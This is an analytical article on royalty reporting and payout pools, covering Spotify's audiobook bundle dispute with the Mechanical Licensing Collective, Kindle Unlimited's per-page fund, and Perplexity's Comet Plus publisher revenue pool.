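One change, however, made writers' pay depend more on figures the companies report. When a big-budget streaming drama was sold to free television abroad, its writer used to be owed a fixed residual. The companies wanted to pay only 1.2% of revenue. Under the compromise, the residual rises or falls in proportion to the foreign revenue the company receives, measured against a benchmark of $281,962.50 for a half-hour programme. If the company reports half the benchmark, the writer gets half the old fixed sum.

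## Streaming royalties for songwriters

A film writer's profit share depends on a definition that the studio drafted, whereas federal regulations fix the royalty rates for songwriters in the United States and define the revenue that the rates apply to. But each streaming service reports its own revenue and plays, and it decides which of the regulations' categories each of its plans falls into. In March 2024 Spotify moved its main subscription plan into a category in which it owes lower royalties, and the body that collects songwriters' royalties has been fighting the change in court ever since.

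A recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. The other covers the song itself and belongs to the songwriter, or to a music publisher that manages the songwriter's rights. Labels negotiate their own prices with streaming services and can refuse to license a recording. Songwriters generally can't, because section 115 of the Copyright Act gives any service that follows its rules a compulsory licence to copy and distribute songs. The fee for this licence is called the mechanical royalty.

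The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of judges at the Library of Congress, sets the rates for five years at a time. Services pay the Mechanical Licensing Collective, or MLC, a non-profit that the US Copyright Office appointed to run the licence from 2021. Every month each service sends the MLC money and a certified report of its revenue and the recordings people played. The MLC works out who controls each song and passes the money on. It processed about $943 million for 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

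### The formula

eCFR's *Royalty rates and calculations*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives a formula with four steps. The service does the first three every month for each of its plans, and the MLC does the last.

1. The service calculates a percentage of the plan's revenue, which rises from 15.1% in 2023 to 15.35% in 2027. It also calculates a percentage of what it pays record labels for the same streams. It keeps the larger sum.
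2. It subtracts performance royalties, which it pays under separate licences for playing songs in public.
3. If the remainder is below a minimum per subscriber, it pays the minimum instead.
4. The MLC divides the money by the number of plays and credits each song accordingly. Long songs count extra, so a six-minute song earns 1.2 plays each time.

The numbers depend on whether a plan offers only music or combines music with something else in a bundle.

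| | Ordinary music plan | Music in a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts | All of it | Music's share of the price |
| Test against label payments | 26.2% of them, up to $1.10 per subscriber | 24.5% of them, with no cap |
| Minimum | 60 cents per subscriber | 33 cents per subscriber who played a song that month |

The test against label payments protects songwriters from a service that reports too little revenue. Labels bargain hard for high payments, so the service can't lower that figure just by rearranging its accounts. The going price in an oil field similarly limits what a company can claim it received from its own affiliate. The regulations also count shares in the service, advances and barter as label payments, so a service can't escape the test by paying labels in something other than cash.

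Suppose a subscriber pays $10.99 a month, Spotify's price in early 2024, and the service pays $5.70 of this to labels and 70 cents in performance royalties (both invented figures). At the 2024 rate of 15.2%, the revenue test gives $1.67. The label test gives $1.49, which the cap reduces to $1.10. The service subtracts the 70 cents in performance royalties from the larger sum, $1.67, and owes the remaining 97 cents as a mechanical royalty.

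### Fifteen hours of audiobooks

In November 2023 Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to Premium, its main paid plan, at no extra charge. For four months it kept reporting Premium as an ordinary music plan. In March 2024 it launched Audiobooks Access, a $9.99 plan that offers the same 15 hours along with music, and began reporting Premium as a bundle.

eCFR's *Regulations of General Application* defines a bundle as a music subscription that customers buy together with other products "having more than token value". The service splits the price in proportion to what each part costs on its own:

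revenue counted for music = price of the bundle × music price ÷ (music price + price of the other products)

Spotify entered $10.99 for music and $9.99 for audiobooks, the price of its new plan. That made music 52.4% of Premium, so a subscriber who paid $10.99 now counted as $5.76 of music revenue. The same $9.99 took a smaller bite out of the more expensive plans. The MLC's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the cut in music revenue at about 40% for the two-person plan and 37% for the family plan. (The September 2025 court order that let the MLC file this complaint gives 37% as the lowest share left for music, which seems to be a misreading, since a 37% cut leaves 63%.)

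For the invented subscriber, the royalty depends on the audiobook price like this:

| Value put on the audiobooks | Revenue counted for music | Revenue test | Label test | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a bundle | $10.99 | $1.67 | $1.10 | $1.67 |
| $1.00 | $10.07 | $1.53 | $1.40 | $1.53 |
| $7.95 | $6.38 | $0.97 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| $9.99 | $5.76 | $0.88 | $1.40 | $1.40 |

At $9.99, the total falls by 27 cents, or 16%. Performance royalties don't change, so the whole loss comes out of the mechanical royalty, which drops 28%, from 97 cents to 70 cents. Without the label test, the mechanical royalty would have dropped to the 33-cent minimum.

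The table also helps explain a claim in Spotify's answer to the MLC's complaint. Spotify said that the cheapest rival audiobook subscription costs $7.95 and that even at that price, royalties would rise by an "extremely small" percentage, according to Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed about The MLC's revived bundling fight* (2025). Yet lowering the audiobook price from $9.99 to $7.95 raises the revenue counted for music by almost 11%. Spotify's claim makes sense only if the label test usually determines what it pays, so that a somewhat larger revenue figure has little effect on royalties.

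If that's right, the MLC gains little by showing that $9.99 is slightly too high a value for the audiobooks, because the royalty for the hypothetical subscriber rises only if they are worth less than about $2.15.

### Is $9.99 a real price?

The regulations give three ways to value part of a bundle, in a fixed order. A service must use the product's standalone price if there is one. Otherwise it must use the price of the most similar product on the American market, or the average price if there are several. If nothing is reasonably similar, it may use another "good faith, reasonable measure" of market value.

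The MLC argues that Audiobooks Access has no standalone price for audiobooks because subscribers get music too. It also argues that no rival product is similar, since Audible Plus and Kobo Plus Listen cost less than $8 a month and don't limit listening, while other services sell credits for books that customers keep. That leaves the good-faith measure, which the MLC thinks $9.99 fails.

The MLC's main evidence comes from Spotify's own prices. In June 2024 Spotify raised the price of Premium to $11.99 and offered existing subscribers Basic, the same plan without audiobooks, for $10.99. The gap suggests that 15 hours of audiobooks are worth about a dollar. The MLC also alleges that Spotify never seriously tried to sell Audiobooks Access. Spotify launched the plan only in the United States, with a 150-word press release, and left it off its homepage for months. The MLC therefore believes that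 a principal purpose of the plan was to create a price for the royalty calculation.

Spotify replies that $9.99 is an ordinary price for audiobooks. Audible Premium Plus costs $14.95 a month, Barnes & Noble's subscription $14.99, and Kobo's combined reading and listening plan $9.99. Spotify says the $7.95 service has virtually no bestsellers. The music in Audiobooks Access is the ad-supported service that anyone can use for free, so the $9.99 pays only for audiobooks.

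The dollar gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because people normally pay less for two products together than separately. In an example from US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), a $10 music plan and a $10 television plan cost $18 together. Television adds only $8 to the price but still counts as half of the bundle. But charging a dollar for something that supposedly sells for $9.99 is a 90% discount, which is hard to explain if many customers wanted it at full price. The number of people who pay $9.99 for Audiobooks Access would be better evidence than either side's comparisons.

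The MLC also has a smaller claim about Audiobooks Access itself. Spotify reports the music that Audiobooks Access subscribers play as part of its free service, which has no minimum royalty. The MLC says that these subscribers, who pay $9.99 for music and audiobooks, have a paid bundle, just as Premium subscribers do. Spotify calls the sum at stake tiny.

### In court

The MLC sued in May 2024, arguing that Premium wasn't a bundle at all. It didn't challenge the $9.99 at first. Claims Journal's *Spotify Wins Dismissal of Lawsuit Over Reduced Royalty Payments* (2025) reports that the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) separately complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

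In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the suit, finding the regulations unambiguous. She reasoned that audiobooks are plainly a different product from music and that 15 hours of them are worth more than a token amount. Her reading of the definition is hard to fault, because the definition doesn't depend on why a service adds a product or whether customers asked for it.

Spotify's position is also fair up to a point, because the publishers had agreed to the definition. Spotify (2026) stresses that the major services and publishers negotiated the 2023–2027 rules together. It adds that the bundle rule exists because subscribers also pay for things that songwriters had no part in, such as books.

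But not every songwriter was represented in those negotiations. When the Board invited comments on the settlement, Jeff Price of the royalty company Word Collections wrote that the NMPA represented less than 2% of American music publishers. He and others pointed out that the biggest publishers belong to the same groups as the biggest record labels, and that the labels could gain if songwriters' share stayed small. They offered no proof that this had influenced the deal. According to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, three songwriters who broadly supported the settlement called the calculation "mind-numbing in complexity". They also warned that services might count podcasts and spoken-word recordings as plays, which would reduce the payment for each song. The Board adopted the settlement despite these criticisms.

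The MLC asked Torres to reconsider her January 2025 ruling rather than appeal it. In September she let the MLC file a new complaint, noting that she had never decided whether Spotify calculated the bundle correctly. The MLC filed it on 1 October, with the two claims about Audiobooks Access, and asked for a jury trial a week later.

The MLC then tried to reopen the original question by asking for permission to appeal before the trial. Spotify objected that the MLC had chosen not to appeal when it could and wanted a second chance a year later. On 1 September 2026, Torres refused permission because she saw too little room for disagreement about the law, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026).

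Spotify had also argued that the MLC singled it out while leaving alone other services that reported in similar ways. In the same order, Torres struck out that defence because the law doesn't require the MLC to pursue every service at the same time. Obligors often raise this complaint when a beneficiary can afford only one big case.

As of December 2026, Spotify Premium still counts as a bundle, and nobody has ruled on the $9.99 price. The MLC can appeal the bundle ruling after its case against Spotify ends. *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) cites a column in The Ankler, a trade publication, which predicts that a major royalty case will begin in February. The column doesn't name the case, so it may be a different one.

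### How much money

In August 2025 Spotify told investors that it would owe about €256 million more (about $290 million, or $18 million a month) for March 2024 to June 2025 if the MLC won everything, plus possible penalties and interest. In June 2026 the NMPA put songwriters' and publishers' losses since the change at about $480 million, also roughly $18 million a month. The Ankler's figure of $592 million over about two and a half years is a little under $20 million a month. Spotify hasn't accepted the other two figures, but its own estimate is close to them on a monthly basis.

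The MLC processed $1,072 million for songs played in 2023, $1,012 million for 2024 and $943 million for 2025. The decline is consistent with Spotify's lower payments, which began in March 2024, but other services may also have paid less. The NMPA says Amazon's bundles cost songwriters about another $20 million.

Spotify made its €256 million estimate before the complaint was narrowed. If the label test limits the effect of a lower audiobook price, the remaining claims may be worth far less than that, unless the jury values the audiobooks at only a dollar or two. Spotify says the remaining claims wouldn't bring a dramatic increase. Most of the money probably depended on whether Premium was a bundle, which Torres decided in the company's favour.

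A service that pays late owes a fee of 1.5% a month until the MLC receives the money, according to eCFR's *Late payments*. On the full €256 million, the fee would already be roughly €90 million without compounding. This is much stricter than the treatment of oil companies that only repaid what they had kept. After three years, the fee reaches 54% of the debt. Under the deterrence formula for taxpayers, underpaying is then unprofitable if the chance of having to repay is at least about 65%. The real threshold is higher because part of the fee only offsets the benefit of holding the money interest-free.

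### The MLC's audits

Congress gave the MLC the right to inspect services' books. The MLC's *DSP Audits* describes the rules. ("DSP" stands for digital service provider, meaning a streaming or download service.)

- The MLC can start an audit of a service only once in any three calendar years.
- An audit can cover up to three full calendar years before the year it starts, and the MLC can't audit the same period twice.
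- An independent certified public accountant with experience of music royalties must do the work. The service has to open its books and answer reasonable requests.
- The money comes from the MLC's operating budget, which the services fund through a charge that the Copyright Royalty Board sets. Songwriters pay nothing, and the MLC passes on any recovered royalties in full.
- If the auditor finds that a service paid too much, it gets a credit.

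These rules avoid the main fault of Gujarat's old pollution audits, because the services pay collectively and the MLC chooses the auditor. Any pressure on the auditor probably favours the songwriters, since a firm that wants more work has to please the MLC.

In January 2024 the MLC sent notices to 49 services, including Spotify, Apple, Amazon and Google, to preserve its right to audit 2021 to 2023. That period ended two months before Spotify Premium became a bundle. The MLC can't start another audit of Spotify before 2027, and if it waits until 2028, it won't be able to audit the records for 2024. Its latest notices cover three small services for 2022 to 2024, according to the US Copyright Office's *Notice of Intent To Audit* (2026).

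No published figure seems to exist for what any of these audits has recovered. The corrections the MLC has published came from the services themselves, in annual reports that adjust their monthly ones. For 2023, those adjustments reduced the total because services reported that they had overpaid. An annual report may well be accurate, but it comes from the same company as the monthly reports.

The MLC is quicker to act when a service sends no payment or no report. In 2025 it sent default notices to 13 services. Eleven fixed the problem, and the MLC ended the licences of the other two, Napster and Music Health. Without the licence, a service needs permission from the owners of every song it streams. The MLC can more easily impose this severe penalty on a small company that has stopped paying than on Spotify, whose departure from the system would also hurt songwriters.

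An audit can catch a wrong figure, such as an undercount of subscribers or label payments that the service left out, but it can't settle a disagreement over how a rule applies. An accountant could confirm that Audiobooks Access costs $9.99, that Spotify counted its subscribers correctly and that 10.99 divided by 20.98 is 52.4%, without settling whether a plan that includes free music has a standalone price for audiobooks. The MLC has a similar dispute with the streaming service Pandora over whether Pandora's ad-supported radio counts as interactive, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* (2026).

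The Board that issues the rules doesn't have final authority over their meaning. In August 2026 a federal appeals court declined to review the Board's reading of licensing requirements in another music service's dispute. The reading isn't binding, and a trial judge will decide how much weight it deserves, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2026). The party owed money may therefore wait years for an answer, even with a good argument, while the party that owes it keeps paying by its own reading of the rules. The Spotify dispute has already lasted more than half of the five-year rate period.

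### Money without an owner

Even when a service has paid the right amount, the MLC still has to find the songwriters. A service knows which recording someone played but often doesn't know who wrote the song. Two songs may share a title, and a songwriter may never have registered.

As of February 2026 the MLC was holding $614.9 million that it hadn't been able to pay out, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. Of this, $328.2 million came from recordings it hadn't matched to any registered song. Another $260.5 million was for songs it had identified but whose owners hadn't claimed their full share. It was withholding the remaining $26.2 million because of ownership disputes and other legal problems. The total was almost 15% of all the royalties it had processed.

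Before 2021, streaming services had to match royalties to song owners themselves, and they kept the money they failed to match. The law that created the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) let them hand this money over, and twenty-one services transferred about $397 million for streams from 2007 to 2020. By June 2026 the MLC had found owners for about 60% of it. The MLC's match rate for newer royalties also improves over time. For 2021 royalties, it rose from 83% at first to 94% by March 2026.

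A collective gives small claimants the strength to sue a company like Spotify, but its members don't all have the same interests. The law requires the MLC eventually to divide unclaimed money among the publishers and songwriters it can identify, in proportion to their market share, and it hopes to begin in 2027. Large publishers will then receive most of the money from songs that may not be theirs. Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on the MLC's board, including one each for the three biggest, so some of the people who oversee the search for owners work for companies that will gain if it fails. There is no sign that this has slowed the search. Between the first distributions and March 2026, the MLC paid out an extra $260 million for 2021 to 2024 by going back over old data.

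### Leaving the formula or changing it

The compulsory rates apply only where there is no private agreement, and publishers with enough bargaining power have made their own deals. In 2025 Universal, Warner Chappell, Kobalt and Sony each signed one with Spotify for the United States. Spotify says the Sony deal will let songwriters share more directly in the growth of streaming. Boles reports that David Israelite, the head of the NMPA, compared such deals to "a hostage exchange during a war". In the NMPA's view, Spotify is mainly buying extra rights with these deals, for instance to show lyrics and videos, so they don't make up for the bundle.

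Other independent publishers, and songwriters without a publisher, still get paid through the MLC, according to Complete Music Update (2025). The deals also weaken their position, because they have the least power to negotiate and now have fewer large allies with a direct stake in the formula. Spotify expects the deals to offset part of anything it may owe if it loses.

The two sides are also arguing about the rules for 2028 to 2032. They filed their proposals with the Board in October 2026, as Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to* (2026) describes. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rates, including 15.35% of revenue. Amazon wants to cut that to 13.4%. The NMPA and a songwriters' association want services to pay the largest of four sums:

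- 20% of revenue;
- 40% of what the service pays record labels;
- $2.40 per subscriber a month;
- $0.004 per play.

Opening bids tend to be extreme. In 2021 the publishers also asked for 20%, while Spotify offered 10.5%, and the settlement was almost exactly halfway between them. The structure of the publishers' proposal matters more than the 20%, because a service can't reduce its payment per subscriber or per play by putting a high price on audiobooks. For the invented subscriber above, 20% of revenue would be $2.20 if Premium counted as ordinary music and $1.15 under Spotify's split. In both cases the label test would give $2.28 and the subscriber test $2.40, so the split would no longer affect the result. Someone who played more than 600 songs in a month would earn songwriters more than $2.40.

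The services reasonably object that a fixed charge takes no account of price. A charge of $2.40 would be 22% of a $10.99 plan but 40% of a $6 plan, and it could discourage cheap plans that bring in new listeners. The current rules reduce this problem by counting a student as half a subscriber. Services would still count the subscribers and plays themselves, but an auditor can check a count much more easily than the value of 15 hours of audiobooks.

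## Publisher payout pools

In a payout pool, the payer decides how much money to share, whereas a government board sets the rates that streaming services owe songwriters in the United States. The payer counts how much people used each claimant's work and divides the money in proportion. It usually keeps the right to change both the sum and the way it counts. Amazon has paid self-published authors this way since it launched its ebook subscription, Kindle Unlimited, in July 2014, and some AI companies now offer news publishers similar terms.

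### How a pool divides the money

The formula is short:

payment = pool × claimant's use ÷ everyone's use

Suppose Amazon sets aside $10 million for a month in which subscribers read 2 billion pages, 100,000 of them in one author's books. She earns $500, or half a cent a page. Her payment can change for several reasons unrelated to her readers.

| What changes | Pool | Her pages | All pages | Her payment |
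|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | 100,000 | 2.0bn | $500 |
| The pool grows by 10% | $11m | 100,000 | 2.0bn | $550 |
| Other authors' readers read more | $10m | 100,000 | 2.5bn | $400 |
| Both of these happen | $11m | 100,000 | 2.5bn | $440 |
| A new counting rule shortens her books by 10% | $10m | 90,000 | 2.0bn | $450 |
| A new counting rule shortens all books by 10% | $10m | 90,000 | 1.8bn | $500 |

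When the pool grows by 10% and total reading by 25%, an author whose own pages read stay the same earns 12% less. So a payer can announce a record pool in a month when the pay per page falls, as Amazon did in July 2023. The fund reached $49.5 million, its highest until then, while the American rate dropped to 0.399 cents per page, the lowest on a list going back to 2015 published by Written Word Media, a marketing company for authors.

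An oil buyer that records too few barrels keeps money it owes for the rest. If a payout pool's total is fixed, a payer saves nothing by undercounting pages, because it still pays out the same total. Undercounting one author's pages moves some of her money to the other authors. The payer's financial interest is in the size of the pool.

### Twelve years of the Kindle fund

Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay a monthly fee, now $11.99 in the United States, and can read as many of the enrolled ebooks as they like. Authors enrol through KDP Select, which bars them from selling the same ebook anywhere else for 90 days at a time.

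| Month | Fund | US rate per page | Pages read (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | $11.5m | 0.58 cents | 2.0 billion |
| June 2018 | $22.6m | 0.46 cents | 4.9 billion |
| June 2021 | $36.5m | 0.44 cents | 8.2 billion |
| June 2025 | $58.1m | 0.43 cents | 13.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $67.0m | about 0.41 cents | 16 billion |

The page totals are rough because they come from dividing a worldwide fund by the American rate, and rates differ between countries. The figures up to 2025 come from Written Word Media. Amazon describes the $67.0 million for June 2026 as "author earnings", which may include bonuses that the older figures leave out. The latest rate comes from *Kindle+ for Authors* (Caron, 2026), a book-marketing consultant's guide, which gives about $1.56 for a full read of a 380-page novel.

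From 2015 to 2025 the fund grew fivefold and the rate per page fell by a quarter. American consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over that period, so an author's pay for one page bought about 45% less in 2025.

The per-page rate has been surprisingly steady for a figure that is supposed to come from dividing the fund by the pages read. Since the start of 2017 it has stayed between 0.40 and 0.52 cents, apart from one obvious misprint in the list, while the fund more than tripled. The fund also shrank every February from 2015 to 2025, when subscribers had fewer days to read. Amazon announces each month's fund after the month has ended, so it can know the page count first. It looks as if Amazon picks a rate it thinks authors will accept and sets the fund to match.

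The idea that Amazon aims for a particular rate per page is an inference from the numbers, but it matters for the incentive to count honestly. If Amazon does aim for a rate, it is in effect setting a price per page that authors learn after the reading is done, and it doesn't pay for pages it doesn't count. At June 2025 rates, counting 10% too few pages would save it $5.8 million a month. There is no evidence that Amazon undercounts.

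Amazon also doesn't have to set the fund at a fixed share of revenue. In 2023 it raised the American subscription price by 20%, from $9.99 to $11.99. The rate per page averaged 0.44 cents over the year before the increase and 0.42 cents over the year after. The fund grew by about 11%, but reading grew faster. If authors had been entitled to a fixed percentage of subscription revenue, they could at least have asked where the increase went.

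Authors' ability to leave does limit Amazon. *Royalties in Kindle+*, Amazon's current help page for authors, explains that the company reviews the fund every month to make enrolment "compelling". Cader (2014), in *KDP Fund Nudges Up Again*, reported that Amazon added a bonus to the November 2014 fund after growing public disappointment among authors. The threat of leaving is weaker from an author who has given Amazon exclusive rights for years, because she would have to find new readers elsewhere.

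### What counts as a page

In its first year, Kindle Unlimited paid for each qualifying loan, whatever the length of the book. Amazon switched to paying per page from 1 July 2015. Amazon explained in its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reprinted, that authors had asked for pay that better matched the length of books and how much of them people read.

Suppose a 50-page guide and a 500-page novel are each borrowed 1,000 times, every reader finishes, and the two authors share $2,200. With payment per loan, each author gets $1,100. With payment per page, the guide's author gets $200 and the novelist gets $2,000. Amazon pays the same total either way. The switch to payment per page was defensible, since payment per loan gives a novelist a reason to publish one book as ten short ones, but in this example it cuts the guide author's income by 82% even though she has as many readers as before.

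Payment per page also requires a definition of a page. Ebook text reflows to fit the reader's screen and chosen font, so Amazon calculates a standardised length for every book, called the Kindle Edition Normalized Page Count. In the first version, formatting could easily change the count. *Even More Details about KENPC* (2015), by the ebook formatting software maker Vellum, describes a test in which a larger font raised the count by 25%. At half a cent a page, that increase would raise the payment for a full read of a 400-page novel from $2.00 to $2.50, and if the fund is fixed, the extra 50 cents comes from other authors. Wider line spacing also raised the count, and professional typesetting could lower it.

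Amazon recalculated every book's length in February 2016 to standardise fonts and spacing better. It said the average count would change by less than 5%. *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount* reports that some fiction authors lost 10% or more of their pages while some non-fiction titles gained. If the total had shrunk by 5%, an author whose books shrank by 10% would have lost about 5% of her pay. When Amazon introduced a third version of the page count, it stressed in a notice, preserved in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019), that the recount would not affect the total payout. That may reassure authors as a group, but an individual author's share could still fall.

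Amazon also decides which reading is genuine. Some people have a motive to fake it, for example by paying strangers to page through a book. Fake reading takes money from honest authors, so somebody has to police it. Under Amazon's *Kindle Direct Publishing Terms and Conditions* (2024), if the company determines that reading came from accounts trying to manipulate its services, it owes the author nothing for subscription reading. It can also reclaim past payments and withhold royalties on all the author's ebooks for up to 90 days while it investigates.

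Following recommendations by France's book mediator, authors based in the country must set a price per page for each ebook in the subscription. But this price has no effect on their royalties, which still come from the fund in proportion to pages read.

### What an author can check

An author can see how many pages subscribers read in each of her books, by date and by national store. She can divide her payment by the number of pages read and compare the result with other authors' results. People know the rate only from such calculations, because Amazon announces the size of the fund but not the pay per page. The method can give wrong figures. For October 2015, BB eBooks, a formatting company, lists 0.481 cents per page, while Written Word Media lists 0.58. The higher figure is probably a mistake, since Written Word Media lists 0.507 for September and 0.492 for November.

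Comparing rates would reveal an arithmetical error or unequal treatment, but not whether the counter had missed some of her pages, because her payment and her report both come from the same count. She could ask a friend with a subscription to read 100 pages and check whether 100 are counted, a small version of the back-checks in Gujarat. But she can't check the total number of pages read by all subscribers, which affects her payment just as much.

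If she does find an error, she has six months from the date of the statement to start a case over it, and the contract lets her recover only the missing money, without interest. As in the oil fields, there is no fine for underpaying. She has to go to arbitration or a small claims court on her own, whereas songwriters have a collective that can audit and sue for all of them. The contract also lets Amazon set the criteria for counting and for dividing the fund "in our sole discretion".

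The contract also has a confidentiality clause covering sales data and other information Amazon gives authors through the programme. Read literally, it would forbid authors from pooling their reports to work out the rate. Authors still post their numbers openly, including in the comments under Written Word Media's list.

### Audiobooks in the same pot

On 22 October 2026 Amazon renamed Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+ and added many more audiobooks (Campbell, 2026, *Amazon rebrands Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+*). American subscribers can listen to them, and Amazon pays authors for listening from the same fund as for reading. It converts listening time into pages, but Caron notes that it hasn't published how.

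When a fund has to cover more pages, the rate per page falls unless the fund grows. If listening added 10% to the June 2026 page count, Amazon would need to raise the fund from $67.0 million to $73.7 million to keep the rate the same. According to Caron, Amazon has told some authors that it is adding money for audio, but it hasn't said how much or for how long. The dilution may be smaller than authors fear, because Amazon pays only once per subscriber for each page, whether the subscriber reads it or listens to it first. Someone who listens to a novel she would otherwise have read adds nothing to the total. Amazon's help page also allows for different rates for reading and listening, which Amazon would also set.

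Many of the new audiobooks have a synthetic narrator, which Amazon calls "virtual voice". These audiobooks join the subscription automatically if the ebook is in it. According to Amazon, an author who wants to keep the ebook in and the synthetic audiobook out has to unpublish the audiobook. Authors who paid a human narrator can choose whether to include each audiobook. Amazon's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice* (2026), updated the day before the launch, let the company decide how to count listening and divide the fund.

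Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*, reports complaints that authors who invested in human narration are losing the most. Robinson reported this on 1 November, and the rate for the first full month is not due until mid-December, so nobody can have seen the effect in a payment yet.

### Perplexity's $42.5 million

Perplexity, a company that answers questions by searching the web with AI, launched a subscription called Comet Plus in August 2025. It costs $5 a month and comes free with its more expensive Pro and Max plans. Perplexity promised publishers 80% of the revenue, keeping 20% for computing costs, and set aside an initial pool of $42.5 million.

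Publishers earn from this pool through visits from people using Perplexity's Comet web browser, citations in answers that draw on their articles, and actions by Comet's AI assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has cooked up a new way to pay publishers* quotes the company's example of an assistant that scans a user's calendar and suggests articles for the day's meetings.

Reports differ on what the 80% applies to. In Digiday's *How Perplexity’s new revenue model works*, an interview with Jessica Chan, the company's head of publisher partnerships, the revenue from all three subscriptions goes into the pool. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* reports that all three paid for the first pool, but that publishers will later receive 80% of revenue from Comet Plus alone. For a Max subscriber, who pays $200 a month and gets Comet Plus free, the possible readings are far apart:

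- $160 a month for publishers if the whole subscription counts, which is hard to believe of a company that also has to pay for computing;
- $4 if Comet Plus counts at its list price;
- nothing if only separate sales of Comet Plus count.

Spotify and the songwriters' collective are in court over a similar question. In Perplexity's case, no regulation defines a bundle, so the answer depends on its contracts.

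At $4 a month from each subscriber, sustaining a $42.5 million pool through separate sales alone would take about 885,000 people subscribing for a full year. Perplexity declined to tell Digiday how many people used Comet a month after the browser's launch.

The counting rule is also private. When Digiday asked Chan whether one kind of use weighs more than another, she replied that the details would be "very specific to our partners" but that the interviewer was "thinking about it correctly". Weights can matter more than the amount of use. Suppose a newspaper and a product-review site share $10,000, and each has 10,000 uses. The newspaper has 8,000 visits and 2,000 citations, while the review site has 1,000 visits, 5,000 citations and 4,000 assistant actions, so their shares depend on how each kind of use is weighted.

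| How Perplexity might weigh the uses | Newspaper | Review site |
|---|---|---|
| All uses equal | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A visit counts four times as much as the others | $7,234 | $2,766 |
| An assistant action counts four times as much as the others | $3,125 | $6,875 |

To tell from its payment which row applied, each publisher would need to know both publishers' counts and the size of the pool. If the weights vary by partner, two publishers with identical use could receive different sums.

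Chan presented the plan as an improvement on services such as Apple News, where in her view publishers have little idea how the revenue is split. She told Axios that Perplexity was offering more transparent payments. Digiday's *Here are the hurdles to Perplexity’s pitch as the publisher-friendly LLM* reports that publishing executives questioned how Perplexity would divide the money. Two hadn't yet managed to meet anyone from the company to hear the details, perhaps because its publisher team had only one person.

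Little information is available about actual payments. Digiday asked Chan about an older programme, in which Perplexity shares advertising revenue with publishers such as Time, Fortune and Der Spiegel. She said that cheques had gone out and that the total wasn't "humongous" yet, but she wouldn't give amounts. She also declined to name the publishers that had joined Comet Plus. Digiday then asked eight members of Perplexity's publisher programme what they were earning. Five declined to answer and two didn't reply. Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech's AI licensing deals* reports that one publishing executive said at the end of 2025 that some revenue was arriving and that it was useful. It also reports that Perplexity was paying a fraction of what OpenAI had offered. None of this shows how much of the $42.5 million publishers have received.

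Several publishers accuse Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to get past blocks on their sites, which gives critics a further reason to doubt its counts. Perplexity denies the accusation. If it is true, an accurate count would require the company to record visits it had tried to hide. News Corp, Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun are among the publishers that have sued Perplexity for copyright infringement.

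### Flat fees, prices and shares

AI companies pay publishers in other ways too, and each one gives the payer a different route to paying less.

| Arrangement | Example | What the payer counts | How it could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | OpenAI's licences | Nothing | Offer less at renewal |
| Price per use | Microsoft's marketplace | Uses | Count too few uses |
| Share of revenue | ProRata's split | Revenue and uses | Leave out some revenue |
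| Pool set by the payer | The Kindle fund | Uses | Set a smaller pool |

A flat fee works like the buyouts Netflix gives the creators of its shows. OpenAI had 18 such deals by the end of 2025, according to Digiday, and publishers were already wondering what would happen when the deals came up for renewal. Microsoft's marketplace pays for each use and began with eight publishers. ProRata, which runs the AI search engine Gist, gives publishers half of its advertising revenue, divided according to how often their work contributes to answers. Perplexity set the size of the Comet Plus pool at first, but the pool is supposed to become a share of revenue.

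Digiday scored these companies based on the views of eight publishers. For transparency, Microsoft and ProRata got 8 out of 10, OpenAI 6 and Perplexity 2. The scores are impressions from a small group, and publishers outside Microsoft's marketplace were less happy with it than those inside. Still, ProRata and Perplexity both divide revenue according to use, so the method alone can't explain why publishers trust ProRata far more. Despite that trust, ProRata's payments to its partners had been minimal, because they were getting half of a small company's advertising revenue.

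An advantage of pools is that they admit people whom nobody would negotiate with. A novelist with one book can join Kindle Unlimited on the same terms as one with fifty. Some publishers told Digiday that they had joined Perplexity's programme because they couldn't get a licence from OpenAI. More than 30 publishers had signed with Perplexity and more than 50 with ProRata, compared with 11 for Microsoft. A pool is also quick to set up, since nobody has to agree on the value of each article, and the payer knows its maximum bill in advance. But small claimants are also the least able to afford a lawyer or an accountant when a payment looks wrong.

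### A second count

The equivalent of an employer's wage report for AI companies' use of articles could come from the publisher's own server, which logs every page request, or from a company that carries the site's traffic. Cloudflare relays traffic for many websites, so it can see which crawlers visit them. TollBit, a start-up, charges AI crawlers for access. Digiday describes both as sources of pay-per-use revenue for publishers. Logs good enough for billing one AI company would also work for checking another's payments.

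How much a publisher can check against its server log depends on the kind of use. It can count visits from people if Comet identifies itself to the site. If Perplexity reports 8,000 visits and the publisher's server recorded 12,000, the publisher can dispute a specific difference. Assistant actions appear in the log if the assistant opens the page while carrying out the task, though the site may mistake the assistant for a person.

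Citations are much harder to count. An AI company can fetch an article once, store it and use it in 5,000 answers, while the publisher's server records a single request. Only the company knows how often it used the article.

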